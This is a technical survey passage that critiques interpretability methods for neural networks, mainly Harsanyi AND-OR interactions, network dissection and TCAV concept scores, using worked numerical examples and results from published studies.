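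They also did not derive η, as they acknowledge, but measured it. In language models, η averaged 0.376 and exceeded 0.1 for 96.6% of inputs. In image classifiers, it averaged 0.247 and exceeded 0.1 for 86.9% of inputs. These are the paper's most useful measurements for judging the theorem, because they show that near-complete cancellation, as in the function with 922 interactions, is uncommon in the networks tested. Applying the bound to another network requires measuring η again.

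A rough calculation indicates how strong the bound is. The effects must add up to the output on the unmasked input, so if that output is close to 1, M is at least about 1. The experiments used an ε of 0.02 relative to the average output change. With that ε and the average η, U is then at least about 130 for language models and about 200 for image classifiers, out of 2,048 possible effects.

The measured counts are lower. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across image classifiers, language models with up to about 14 billion parameters and a classifier of three-dimensional shapes, and model size made little difference. The 100 largest effects and a constant account for 99.7% of the variation in the 1,024 outputs (an R² of 0.997). An identity doesn't explain why 101 numbers can replace the outputs so closely, because a function with unrelated outputs would normally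 have no such short list.

For image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues counted interactions among only ten of the 25 blocks. To test monotonicity and smoothness, they merged neighbouring blocks into 13 larger variables that cover the whole grid. They therefore tested the criteria and counted the interactions on different sets of masked images, which weakens the link between the theorem and these counts.

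### Functions without sparse interactions

Parity is the clearest counterexample. Suppose that the output is 1 if an odd number of variables are visible and 0 if the number is even. One variable has an effect of 1. A pair has an effect of 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, and a set of three has an effect of 4. In general,

I(S) = (−1)^(|S|−1) · 2^(|S|−1)

for every non-empty set. With ten variables all 1,023 effects differ from zero, and the largest is −512, although the output itself never leaves the range from 0 to 1. Of these effects, 386 exceed 5% of the largest. The average output alternates between 0 and 1 as more variables become visible, which violates monotonicity.

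Ren and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether a sequence of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones. The network reached 100% accuracy on its 1,000 training sequences, and p was between 9.9 and 19.7, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 for the language models. Ren and colleagues consider the task atypical because it contains "no inference patterns for classification". This explanation comes close to defining an inference pattern as whatever a few ANDs can describe.

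Parity is very simple when described with different building blocks. If each visible variable has the value −1 and each masked variable has the value 1, the output is (1 − p)/2, where p is the product of the ten values. This single product replaces 1,023 effects. Sparsity therefore depends on the choice of building blocks, and a network can follow a short rule that takes a great many ANDs and ORs to describe. Ren and colleagues mention periodic functions, such as the sine of the sum of the inputs, as another case.

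Noise also destroys sparsity. Chen and colleagues prove that if every output has independent noise with variance σ², the noise in the effect of a set S has variance 2^|S| · σ². For a set of ten variables, its standard deviation is 32 times that of the noise in a single output. A trained network normally gives the same output each time for the same input, so "noise" here means small irregularities in the outputs that don't correspond to any AND or OR.

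The group's remedy is to let the optimiser adjust each output slightly. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, suggest allowing up to 5% of the difference between the unmasked and fully masked outputs, while Ren and colleagues used 4% and Chen and colleagues used 2%.

The same amplification means that this adjustment can change effects a lot. A five-word effect is a sum of 32 outputs with plus and minus signs, so changing each output by 4% of the whole output difference can shift the effect by up to 128% of that difference. Optimising for small effects could remove a real five-word interaction along with the noise. Ren and colleagues made this adjustment before counting the salient interactions and before plotting the near-zero effects of high-order sets, which are their evidence for the limit on order. The plots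 therefore support the assumption less strongly than plots based on the unadjusted outputs would.

High-order OR relations are a separate problem because they violate the limit on order. Ren and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises the sky if any one of many patches is blue. With ten patches, a pure OR corresponds to 1,023 AND effects of equal size, even though it satisfies monotonicity and the limit on loss under masking. They treat the whole OR as one concept and subtract it, after which the remaining ANDs may be sparse.

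The 2026 theorem includes ORs from the start, but this example still fails the smoothness condition unless C is at least 10, because the output rises from 0 to 1 when the first patch appears and then stays there. The theorem's criteria would therefore exclude a function that can be explained in one line. This means the criteria are sufficient at best, and networks may have sparse interactions without meeting them.

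### Which variables, and which baseline?

Even where sparsity holds, the resulting list of interactions depends on decisions that the theorems take as given, such as the choice of variables. Chen and colleagues write that when they select only some of the words in an input, a faithful explanation covers only the logic among those words.

The words left in the background still influence the result. If the analyst always leaves "hand" visible in the "green hand" example, the effect of "green" becomes 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8, and the interaction between "green" and "hand" is no longer in the list. The model still depends on the phrase, but the explanation now shows only an effect of "green". Sparsity seems less sensitive to the choice of variables. When Ren and colleagues enlarged the parts of handwritten digits from 3 × 3 pixels to 5 × 5 and 7 × 7, the effects remained sparse. Chen and colleagues also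 found a close match when they used all 15 tokens of a sentence as variables.

The baseline value can change the number of interactions. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, consider the function w · (x₁ − 2) · (x₂ − 3) at the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 4. With baseline values of 2 and 3, masking either variable makes the output zero, and there is one interaction, with an effect of w. With baseline values of 1 and 1, there are four effects:

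| Set | Baselines 2 and 3 | Baselines 1 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| empty set | 0 | 2w |
| x₁ | 0 | −4w |
| x₂ | 0 | −3w |
| x₁, x₂ | w | 6w |

Each column adds up to w and matches all four masked outputs exactly. Ren, Zhou and colleagues prove that, for a product of this kind, r wrong baseline values can turn one interaction into as many as 2^r.

They also compared baselines on real networks. They divided the effects that remain or newly appear after masking by the original effects, so a lower ratio is better.

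| Baseline | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values likely given the visible part | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

A baseline of zero did worst on handwritten digits, where it has been one of the group's standard choices. The average value did well on the digits but worst on the photographs. The learned baseline did best on both, as expected, because the method defines the optimal baseline as the one that gives the simplest explanation.

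This definition is reasonable for finding a readable explanation, but it makes it harder to use sparsity as evidence about the network. If the analyst chooses the baseline that makes the list of effects short, a short list is partly a result of that choice.

Masked inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data. Ren, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a bird whose forehead, eyes and beak are blacked out, so that the masks form a black line that the network reacts to. Blurring instead leaves part of the feature in place. Universal matching holds however odd the masked inputs are, because the interactions reproduce whatever the network outputs on them. An interaction may therefore describe how the network responds to black patches rather than how it recognises birds.

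### Two explanations of the same outputs

As the "green hand" example showed, more than one combination of AND and OR effects can match the same outputs, whereas the effects are unique if only ANDs or only ORs are used. With ten variables, there are 2,048 unknown effects and only 1,024 outputs. Universal matching therefore can't determine the split between AND and OR effects, so it has to be chosen by preferring a small total absolute effect.

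Chen and colleagues, from the same group, tested how much this matters. They used BERT, an early language model, to classify the sentiment of a sentence as positive or negative. To explain the classification, they ran the optimiser twice on the same model and sentence, with different starting values for the split, and kept the 100 strongest interactions each time. The two lists shared only 21% of their interactions.

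They attribute this to different local minima of the objective. But the basic objective, a sum of absolute values of linear expressions, is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. Either the two lists are equally good explanations, like the two lists for "green hand", or at least one run stopped before reaching the minimum. Better optimisation would fix only the second problem. Li and Zhang usually start with all the adjustable numbers at zero, which makes the result repeatable but gives no reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

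Chen and colleagues respond by explaining several networks at once and favouring interactions that the networks share. This adds a reason for choosing one list of interactions over another, because shared interactions are less likely to be accidents of one network. Favouring them is a further assumption about which explanation is right, and universal matching holds with or without it.

An analyst can avoid the ambiguity of the AND-OR version by using only ANDs, but the list is then much longer wherever the network relies on an OR. For someone who wants to know whether a model relies on a particular phrase, 21% agreement between two runs is a serious problem, and a high R² does not reveal it.

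### From sparse interactions to concepts

Once the analyst has chosen the variables, the baseline and the split, the effects depend only on the network's outputs for masked inputs. Two networks that give the same outputs for these inputs therefore have the same interactions, even if they compute those outputs in completely different ways. Because interactions describe how the network as a whole responds to masking, even sparse effects aren't evidence that any component inside the network detects these ANDs and ORs.

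Zhang and colleagues describe their method as projecting the network's actual patterns onto the space of AND-OR interactions, which they concede are "not the only possible representation". The parity function shows how much can depend on the choice of that space. In the same paper, they also suggest that interactions may be a "fundamental explanation" of neural networks. The theorems don't support this stronger description, because they concern the number of terms in one chosen representation and don't compare it with others.

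The group's main argument for the stronger reading is that the same interactions recur in different inputs and different networks. Ren and colleagues argue that recurrence across inputs already follows from sparsity and universal matching, since otherwise the total number of patterns in a network would be "explosively large". But both results concern one input at a time and do not limit that total. A network could have 30 salient interactions in each of a million sentences without using any of them twice, so whether interactions recur has to be tested by experiment.

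## Do the same interactions recur across inputs and across models?

Li and Zhang ran such experiments in 2023 because they were unsure whether I(S) is a concept the network has learned or only a mathematical transformation of its output. They reasoned that a learned concept should recur, while a mere transformation would probably give different sets for different inputs.

A set of variables can recur across inputs only if each variable means the same thing in every input. Patch 7 may show a wing in one photograph and reeds in another, so the pair of patches 7 and 12 doesn't mean the same thing in both. Li and Zhang therefore used inputs with matching parts. They divided 100 three-dimensional motorbikes, 50 faces with glasses and 20 birds into eight to ten named parts each, such as "front wheel" or "left eye". They also used handwritten digits and two tables of data, whose columns already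 match across inputs.

### Four tests

The simplest test counts the salient interactions of an input x, which form the set Ω_x. At the usual threshold of 5% of the largest effect, each input had about 20 to 80 salient interactions.

To measure transfer across inputs, Li and Zhang counted how often each set was salient among inputs of one class and put the k most frequent sets into a "dictionary" D_k. Its coverage is the average share of an input's salient sets that it contains:

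ρ(k) = average over x of |D_k ∩ Ω_x| / |Ω_x|

With a stricter threshold of 10% of the largest effect, dictionaries of 30 to 100 sets usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient sets. For example, the set {light, front wheel, mid frame} raised the "motorbike" score on each of five motorbikes shown in the paper. Another set, {handle, front wheel, front frame}, usually lowered the score, although people would not normally count those parts as evidence against a motorbike.

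For transfer across models, the measure is the share of one network's salient sets that a second network has too:

γ = |Ω₁ ∩ Ω₂| / |Ω₁|

Li and Zhang compared pairs of networks, some with the same architecture but different random starting values and others with different architectures. They kept the second network's threshold at 5% of its largest effect and raised the first network's from 5% to 30%. Overlap rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, whereas for randomly chosen sets it was usually below 0.05. The table gives the figures for pairs of VGG networks, a common type of image classifier, that recognise the handwritten digit 3. Adversarial training means training on images with small changes designed to mislead the network.

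| Threshold for the first network | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-13, ordinary training | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| VGG-13, adversarial training | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, ordinary training | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

So the strongest interactions of one network are nearly always salient in the other, but at equal thresholds roughly two in five are not.

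The last test concerns the sign of an effect. Among the images of a class in which S is salient, let m⁺ be the number where it raises the class score and m⁻ the number where it lowers it. Then

β(S) = max(m⁺, m⁻) / (m⁺ + m⁻)

is 1 if the sign never changes and 0.5 if it is evenly split. The average, weighted by how often each set is salient, was usually above 0.8.

Li and Zhang call β "discrimination power", but it measures only consistency, because all the images come from one class. A set that added 1 to the "glasses" score of every face, with or without glasses, would have a β of 1 but would not help tell the two apart.

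### How much recurrence would chance produce?

The random control for overlap between models is weak because it treats a single variable and a set of seven as equally likely to be salient. If the second network has 50 salient sets out of 1,024, any randomly chosen set has about a 5% chance of being among them.

In practice, low-order sets are more likely to recur, partly because there are so few of them. Ten variables form 10 single-variable sets and 45 pairs, but 252 sets of five. Suppose two networks each have 50 salient sets: 8 single variables, 15 pairs, 15 triples and 12 sets of four. If each network's sets were chosen at random within each order, the networks would still share about 14, or 28%. An overlap of 0.56 or 0.61 is well above that, but by a factor of about two rather than more than ten.

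How much this matters depends on the orders of the salient sets. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found more salient sets at middle orders than at low or high orders in the networks it examined. Coincidences are rare at middle orders, so a control matched for order might not be much higher than 5% for those networks.

Dictionary coverage also needs to be compared with chance. In the 2026 version of the test, Zhang and colleagues used 50 faces and 100 motorbikes with nine parts each, and included OR interactions. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient ones for the faces and 68.7% for the motorbikes. They report no random comparison. A dictionary of 100 interactions chosen at random from the roughly 1,000 possible ones would cover about 10%. But they chose the most frequent interactions in the same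 images they used to measure coverage, which raises the chance level. If each of the 50 faces had 20 salient interactions scattered at random, the 100 most frequent would cover about 30% of them, so this selection can't explain the 83.0% coverage.

Some of the consistency in signs may also come from small samples. If every sign were equally likely to be positive or negative, β would average about 0.59 for a set that is salient in 20 images, 0.69 for one salient in five, and exactly 1 for one salient in a single image. Weighting by frequency reduces this problem, and sets that recur often would still be unlikely to average above 0.8 by chance.

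### Networks that fail the tests

Networks trained on corrupted data are a better control than random sets, because their interactions also add up exactly to the output. If the algebra alone made interactions recur, they should still recur in these networks.

Li and Zhang trained small networks to predict a person's location in a building from wifi signal strengths. In one series of experiments, they assigned random labels to a growing share of the training examples. In another, they added noise by replacing each input x with (1 − δ)·x + δ·ε, where ε is random noise and δ sets its strength. As either kind of corruption increased, dictionaries of a given size covered fewer of the salient sets, and the signs became less consistent. A network can learn wrong labels only by memorising individual examples, so one would expect its interactions to be specific to those examples.

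This is the most convincing result in the paper. It shows that coverage and sign consistency depend on what the network has learned, although the experiment uses only one small dataset.

In a third experiment, Li and Zhang added a shortcut to the task of telling pictures of birds from pictures of background. They coloured all the birds blue and all the backgrounds red, so that colour alone gave the answer, and accuracy rose from about 96% to 100%. They then measured what share of the total salient effect came from interactions among several parts rather than from parts acting separately. This share was usually low for networks trained on the coloured pictures, because they could identify a bird from any blue patch without combining parts such as a head and a wing.

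A low share of multi-part interactions is therefore a possible but unreliable sign of a shortcut, because some tasks are simple and a shortcut can involve several parts. Recurrence doesn't help identify shortcuts either. In the Waterbirds classifier, {water} would probably be salient in most pictures of waterbirds, nearly always raise the "waterbird" score, and appear in any other network trained on the same pictures. It would rightly pass all the tests for a learned concept, because the network has learned it, but the tests don't distinguish a concept that is relevant to the task from one that merely predicts the label.

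### Do language models share interactions?

Words in different sentences don't correspond the way parts of different faces do, so the group's studies of language models give two models the same prompt and compare their interactions.

Such comparisons run into the ambiguity of splitting an output into ANDs and ORs, which left Chen and colleagues with only 21% overlap between two runs on the same model. Their solution is to explain m models together, choosing the splits that minimise

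Σ over S of max over i of |I_i(S)| + α · Σ over i and S of |I_i(S)|

where I_i(S) is the effect in model i and α is between 0 and 1. ANDs and ORs each contribute a sum of this form. If one model has an effect of 1 for some set, giving another model the same effect adds nothing to the first term, whereas giving it an effect of 1 for a different set adds 1.

Chen and colleagues found more overlap with this objective than with separate extraction, both between two sizes of BERT and between two image classifiers with different architectures. But the objective rewards overlap, so the increase is not independent evidence that the models share interactions. They also suggest that a task probably has a set of "ultimate interactions" on which well-trained networks converge, though two image classifiers for handwritten digits are weak evidence for this.

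Zhang and colleagues compared two pairs of language models from different families, such as Qwen2.5-7B and a DeepSeek model built on Llama. Sharing of interactions was highest for single words and pairs of words. Zhang and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' method but don't specify whether they used the joint objective.

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) extracted interactions from each model separately, so the method did not reward overlap. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models with the same sign. Each prediction had 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 non-shared ones. Yet among newer models such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction score.

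These figures are compatible because of how Lou and colleagues measure the share:

κ = average over prompts of |v_shared| / (|v_shared| + |v_non|)

Here v_shared and v_non are the signed sums of the shared and non-shared effects. Suppose the shared effects are all positive and add up to 2.4, while the positive non-shared effects add up to 3 and the negative ones to −2. Then κ is 2.4/(2.4 + 1), or 71%, although shared interactions make up only 32% of the total absolute effect.

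Lou and colleagues interpret the cancelling effects as noise. Some of them may be, but effects that cancel on the full prompt may not cancel once a word is masked. If masking one word removed only the 2 in negative effects, the non-shared sum would rise from 1 to 3 and κ would fall to 44%. The high values of κ therefore describe the model's behaviour on the full prompt, but not necessarily on variations of it.

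The large number of non-shared interactions is equally hard to interpret. Even 22 shared interactions out of 80 is only 28%, close to the 21% that Chen and colleagues found between two runs on a single model, so some of the apparent difference between models could come from the extraction procedure. Comparing each model with itself, using different starting values for the split, would show how much.

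The older models BERT-large and RoBERTa-large had low similarity to other models, but age may not be the reason, since they were trained to fill gaps in a text rather than to continue it. The sample was also small, with 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, and the largest models had about 14 billion parameters. Lou and colleagues call their results preliminary and acknowledge that they did not test larger models or closed frontier models.

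### Which interactions carry over to new data?

A network generalises if it performs well on data it wasn't trained on. Since its output is a sum of interactions, one can also ask whether each interaction generalises. Zhou and colleagues averaged each interaction's effect over a class's training examples and, separately, over its test examples. For each order, they then added up the smaller of each interaction's two averages and divided by the sum of the larger ones, treating positive and negative effects separately. This ratio is 1 if the training and test averages are identical, and it was usually higher for low-order interactions than for high-order ones.

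Zhang and colleagues used a second network instead. They split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories, in half. They trained the network under study (the target model) on one half and a network with the same architecture (the baseline model) on the other. They then computed the interactions of both networks on the same images, and classed a salient interaction of the target model as generalisable if the baseline model shared it.

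The measure is sound because two networks trained on different images are unlikely to memorise the same chance pattern. By this measure, over 70% of the first-order effect was generalisable, compared with 32.75% of the sixth-order effect. The proportion was 42.7% for all positive effects and 31.6% for all negative effects.

Chance agreement is higher for simple interactions than for complex ones, so the raw figures may overstate how much more trustworthy the simple ones are. With ten variables, both networks may well find most of the single variables salient, and even random signs would then agree half the time. There are 210 possible sets of six, so two networks would rarely pick the same one by chance. The 32.75% agreement on complex interactions is therefore arguably more impressive than the 70% on simple ones.

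The design can also misclassify interactions in both directions. Zhang and colleagues maintain that everything the baseline model has learned generalises to its half of the data, but that model can also memorise its training images. An interaction it lacks may still be valid, since even networks trained on identical data learn different interactions, and the VGG pairs had an overlap of about 0.6. A shortcut present in both halves also counts as generalisable. In a random split of the Waterbirds training set, for example, bird and background would agree in about 95% of the images in each half.

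High-order interactions may fail to recur simply because they are numerically unstable. Li and Zhang found that adversarial changes to an image altered interactions by 0.81 times their original size for single variables and 14.89 times for sets of six. The same amplification makes high-order effects sensitive to noise. Low recurrence at high orders is therefore evidence of instability, but not necessarily of memorised training examples.

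### Two phases of training

The group has also followed interactions through training. According to *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN*, a randomly initialized network has mainly medium-order interactions. This is roughly what one would expect from irregular outputs, since most possible sets are of medium order.

In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions weaken and low-order ones grow. Zhang and colleagues found that after eight passes through Tiny-ImageNet, most of the effect came from single variables and pairs. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) reports that by the end of this phase, interactions are weaker the higher their order.

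In the second phase, the network learns interactions of gradually increasing order. This phase begins at about the time the network's test error starts to diverge from its training error, the usual sign of overfitting. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical proof of the two phases and reports that it predicts the measured changes well.

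The match in timing makes it plausible that complex interactions contribute to overfitting, but it doesn't show that every complex interaction is overfitted. The network behind the generalisable shares above was trained for 256 passes, far into the second phase, yet about a third of its sixth-order effect was still shared with a network trained on different images.

### Reasons for networks to agree

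The experiments are good evidence that interactions are not just an artifact of the algebra. The same interactions recur in well-trained networks more often than chance would explain, and they recur less often when the training data are corrupted.

It is less clear whether recurring interactions are the units networks compute with. Models that respond similarly to masked inputs have similar interactions, however they work internally, and networks that learn the same task from the same data are likely to respond similarly. It would be useful to compare them with a very different kind of model, such as a set of decision trees trained on the same table. If the trees had the same interactions, the recurrence would reflect the data rather than anything particular to neural networks.

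The choice of variables can also produce agreement. Lou and colleagues excluded words with little meaning, such as articles and prepositions, chose ten of the remaining words as variables, and left everything else visible. They also explained a next word that both models ranked highly. Two models will tend to look similar if they agree on the prediction and can differ only in how they use ten informative words.

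Li and Zhang are cautious about the stronger reading and concede that it is "hard to say that the interaction concept is an essential explanation". Nearly all of this evidence comes from one group. Quanshi Zhang co-authored the work on the 2023 tests, the method for extracting shared interactions, the language model comparisons and the training studies. The studies therefore share many choices about masking, thresholds and what counts as the same interaction. Li and Zhang have released their code, so other researchers could repeat the tests with controls matched for order.

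## How do network dissection and concept activation vectors define a concept?

Unlike Harsanyi interactions, network dissection and concept activation vectors start from the activations inside a network. Both also need a probe dataset of images that people have labelled with concepts such as "water" or "striped". The labels make the resulting concepts easy to name. Network dissection doesn't measure whether the network's output depends on these concepts, and the TCAV score measures this only in part.

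### Network dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) treats each unit of an image classifier as a possible detector of one concept. A unit here is a whole channel, which outputs a coarse grid of numbers called an activation map. The values are high wherever the image matches the channel's filter.

Their probe dataset, Broden, combines five existing image collections and covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that a concept occupies, while labels for textures and scenes apply to the whole image. The method has five steps:

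1. Run all the images through the network and record the activation map of unit k for each image x.
2. Find the threshold T_k that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and highlight the pixels where it reaches T_k. Call this region M_k(x).
4. For each concept c, compare M_k(x) with the labelled region L_c(x) by computing their intersection over union (IoU).
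5. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU, provided that this is above 0.04.

The formula for step 4 is

IoU(k, c) = Σ over x of |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ over x of |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The numerator counts the pixels that are both highlighted and labelled, and the denominator counts those that are highlighted, labelled or both. A perfect match gives 1. Both counts exclude images that have no labels in the concept's category, such as "object" or "texture".

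Take an invented probe dataset of three photographs with 100 pixels each (a real unit would highlight a much smaller share):

| Photograph | Highlighted pixels | Water pixels | Both | At least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gull on a lake | 20 | 50 | 18 | 52 |
| Sparrow in a tree | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Harbour | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 36 | 80 | 28 | 88 |

The IoU for "water" is 28/88, or about 0.32. If the other eight highlighted pixels all show sky, which covers 90 pixels in total, the IoU for "sky" is 8/(36 + 90 − 8), or about 0.07. Both values exceed the cutoff, but the unit receives only the label "water", so the description omits the unit's response to sky.

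A cutoff of 0.04 is low. If a unit highlights as many pixels as a concept covers, the two regions need to share only about 8% of their pixels. But a much higher cutoff would exclude large concepts, because the IoU depends partly on how much space a concept takes up. If a unit highlights 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 10%, the IoU can't exceed 0.05 even when every highlighted pixel is correct. At the 0.04 cutoff, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can't become the label of such a unit. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs changed the number of labelled units but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

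Network dissection summarises a layer by counting the distinct concepts that its units match. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, and more objects and parts appeared in the fifth. Networks trained to recognise scenes matched more concepts than those trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene consists of several objects.

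### How good are the labels?

Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers whether an automatic label described most of the image regions that strongly activated a unit. They included only units for which workers had already accepted a human-written description. In the first layer of AlexNet, workers accepted 37% of the automatic labels and, in a second round, 82% of the human descriptions. In the fifth layer, where the automatic labels had their highest acceptance rate, the figures were 71% and 91%.

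Some of these failures come from the vocabulary. If a unit responds to something Broden doesn't include, it gets a poor label or none, even if its role would be clear to a person looking at the images.

A more basic worry is that single units may not be special. If almost any direction in activation space matched some concept, labelling a unit would reveal little about how the network organises information. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts matched by the units fell by 80%. The next layer can reverse the rotation exactly, so the classifier's predictions need not change.

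Network dissection finds five times as many concepts in the original network as in the rotated one, which is good evidence that concepts line up with individual units more often than they would by chance. Harsanyi interactions differ sharply in this respect, because the rotation leaves them unchanged.

### Removing units

If the network is written as f = g ∘ h, where h computes the activations and g computes the output from them, the IoU depends only on h. A unit could match "water" perfectly and still have no effect on the prediction, because g could give it zero weight.

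To test a unit's role, one can set its activations to zero and measure how the predictions change. Bau, Zhou and co-authors did this in a 2020 follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They found that a scene classifier's accuracy on a particular class depended heavily on a few units, whose labels often suited the scene, such as "snow" for ski resorts.

If removing a unit lowers accuracy, the unit matters to the network, but perhaps not because of the concept in its label. If removing the "water" unit in the three-photograph example lowered accuracy, the cause could be its response to sky. Removing an important unit may also leave accuracy unchanged because another unit carries the same information, which is the redundancy that OR interactions describe.

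Network dissection gives a reproducible measure of how much a unit's activations overlap with a human label on a given set of images. Because it uses human labels, it has some human alignment by construction. Testing fidelity requires a further experiment, such as removing the unit, and the method does not measure completeness.

### From example images to a TCAV score

A concept activation vector, which is perpendicular to the plane separating concept images from random ones, can combine many units. Call this vector v, scale it to length 1, and let g_k be the function that turns activations into the logit of class k. For an image x, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* defines the sensitivity of class k to the concept as a directional derivative:

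S(x) = lim as ε → 0 of [g_k(h(x) + εv) − g_k(h(x))] / ε = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v

The gradient ∇g_k contains the logit's rate of change with respect to each activation. Its dot product with v is S(x), the logit's rate of change for a small step along v. The TCAV score is the share of images in class k for which S(x) is positive.

Any set of images produces a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. To screen out meaningless vectors, the analyst retrains the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different set of random images each time. A t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the scores with those of random CAVs, which are trained on random images in place of concept images. This comparison is safer because the average score of random CAVs can differ from 0.5.

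In two widely used image classifiers, TCAV linked "red" to fire engines and "striped" to zebras, as expected. It also linked "female" to aprons. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the score failed the significance test.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* also describes a controlled test using pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom. The researchers trained four networks, varying how often the word was wrong. They then removed the words and measured accuracy, because a network that had relied on the pictures should still do well. The TCAV scores agreed closely with this check. All four networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, but for cucumbers, how much they relied on the picture or the word varied with how often the word was wrong.

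The test was unusually favourable to TCAV in that the caption could be cleanly separated from the pictured object, which few concepts allow. For the caption CAVs, the researchers shuffled all the pixels outside the caption, so the probe images contained the word but no recognisable cab or cucumber.

### A perfect score for an unused concept

Suppose a bird classifier has two activations in the chosen layer, h₁ and h₂. h₁ measures how much the bird looks like a waterbird, and h₂ measures how much water is visible. The waterbird logit is h₁, so this classifier ignores the background, as it should.

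To check this, an analyst collects pictures of water, most of which happen to include waterbirds. The average activations are (3, 4) for these pictures and (0, 0) for the random images, and both sets scatter equally in all directions around their averages. The best separating plane is then perpendicular to (3, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

The gradient of the logit is (1, 0) for every image, so every derivative is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Because all the derivatives are positive, the TCAV score for "water" is 1. The significance test doesn't detect the error, because new random images hardly change the vector and the score stays at 1. The analyst would conclude that the classifier relies on water and might try to fix a fault it doesn't have.

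The result depends entirely on which birds appear in the water pictures:

| Pictures of water | CAV | Derivative | TCAV score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More waterbirds than in the random images | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Equally many waterbirds | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Fewer waterbirds than in the random images | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0 |

The middle row has the correct CAV, but its score of 0 is misleading. That score usually indicates that a concept counts against the class, but here it is 0 because the derivative is exactly zero and the formula counts only positive values. In practice, small errors in the CAV would push the derivative slightly above or below zero, so the score would jump between 1 and 0 from run to run.

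Testing the CAV by intervention, as SwordBench does, wouldn't expose the error in the first row either. Removing the component along the CAV from activations of (3, 4) leaves (0, 0), and the logit falls from 3 to 0 because this also removes the bird. Masking the water in the image does expose the error, provided that the analyst has divided the photograph into bird and water. The logit stays at 3, so the Harsanyi interaction of {water} is zero.

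Nicolson and colleagues produced the same kind of error in real networks. They generated pictures of simple shapes with different colours and textures, and trained one network on all combinations and another on pictures in which only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", the first network had high TCAV scores only for "striped" and "triangle". The second also had a high score for "red", which isn't part of the class definition. They infer that this network probably didn't use the colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles.

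That inference is plausible but not certain. A network could slightly raise its triangle logit for red, which is good evidence for a triangle in its training data, and still recognise all striped triangles that aren't red. Comparing its logits for red and blue striped triangles would show whether the inference is correct.

### Effect size and saturation

The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, so it can rank concepts in the wrong order. Suppose one concept raises the logit at a rate of 0.001 for all images of a class, while another raises it at a rate of 5 for 70% of them and lowers it at a rate of 0.001 for the rest. The TCAV scores are 1 and 0.7, although the second concept has a far larger effect. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* acknowledges that a different measure could include the size of the derivatives.

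The problem is worst at the last hidden layer, where each logit of a standard classifier is a weighted sum of the activations. The gradient is then the same for every image, as in the bird example, so the score of a single CAV can only be 0 or 1.

The derivative can also miss a concept that the classifier uses. Suppose the logit rises with the amount of water only up to a limit, as in min(h₂, 1). For a picture with h₂ = 3, a small change in h₂ leaves the logit the same, so the derivative is zero. Removing all the water would still lower the logit by 1. If h₂ is above 1 for every picture in the class, the TCAV score is 0 even with a perfect CAV.

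TCAV guarantees only a correct count of the images for which a small step along v raises the logit. The count is about water only if v represents water and nothing else. The scores for different concepts also don't add up to the output.

### Changing the probe dataset

Both methods might still be reliable in practice if different probe datasets led to the same concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by explaining a scene classifier once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, two of the image collections in Broden.

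For network dissection, they compared the labels of 123 units. Their main text counts 60 units with very different labels and their appendix counts 69, so roughly half of the labels changed. Some examples, with the IoU in brackets:

| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | plant (0.08) | potted plant (0.19) |
| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) |
| 257 | tent (0.04) | bus (0.28) |
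| 446 | pool table (0.19) | TV (0.09) |

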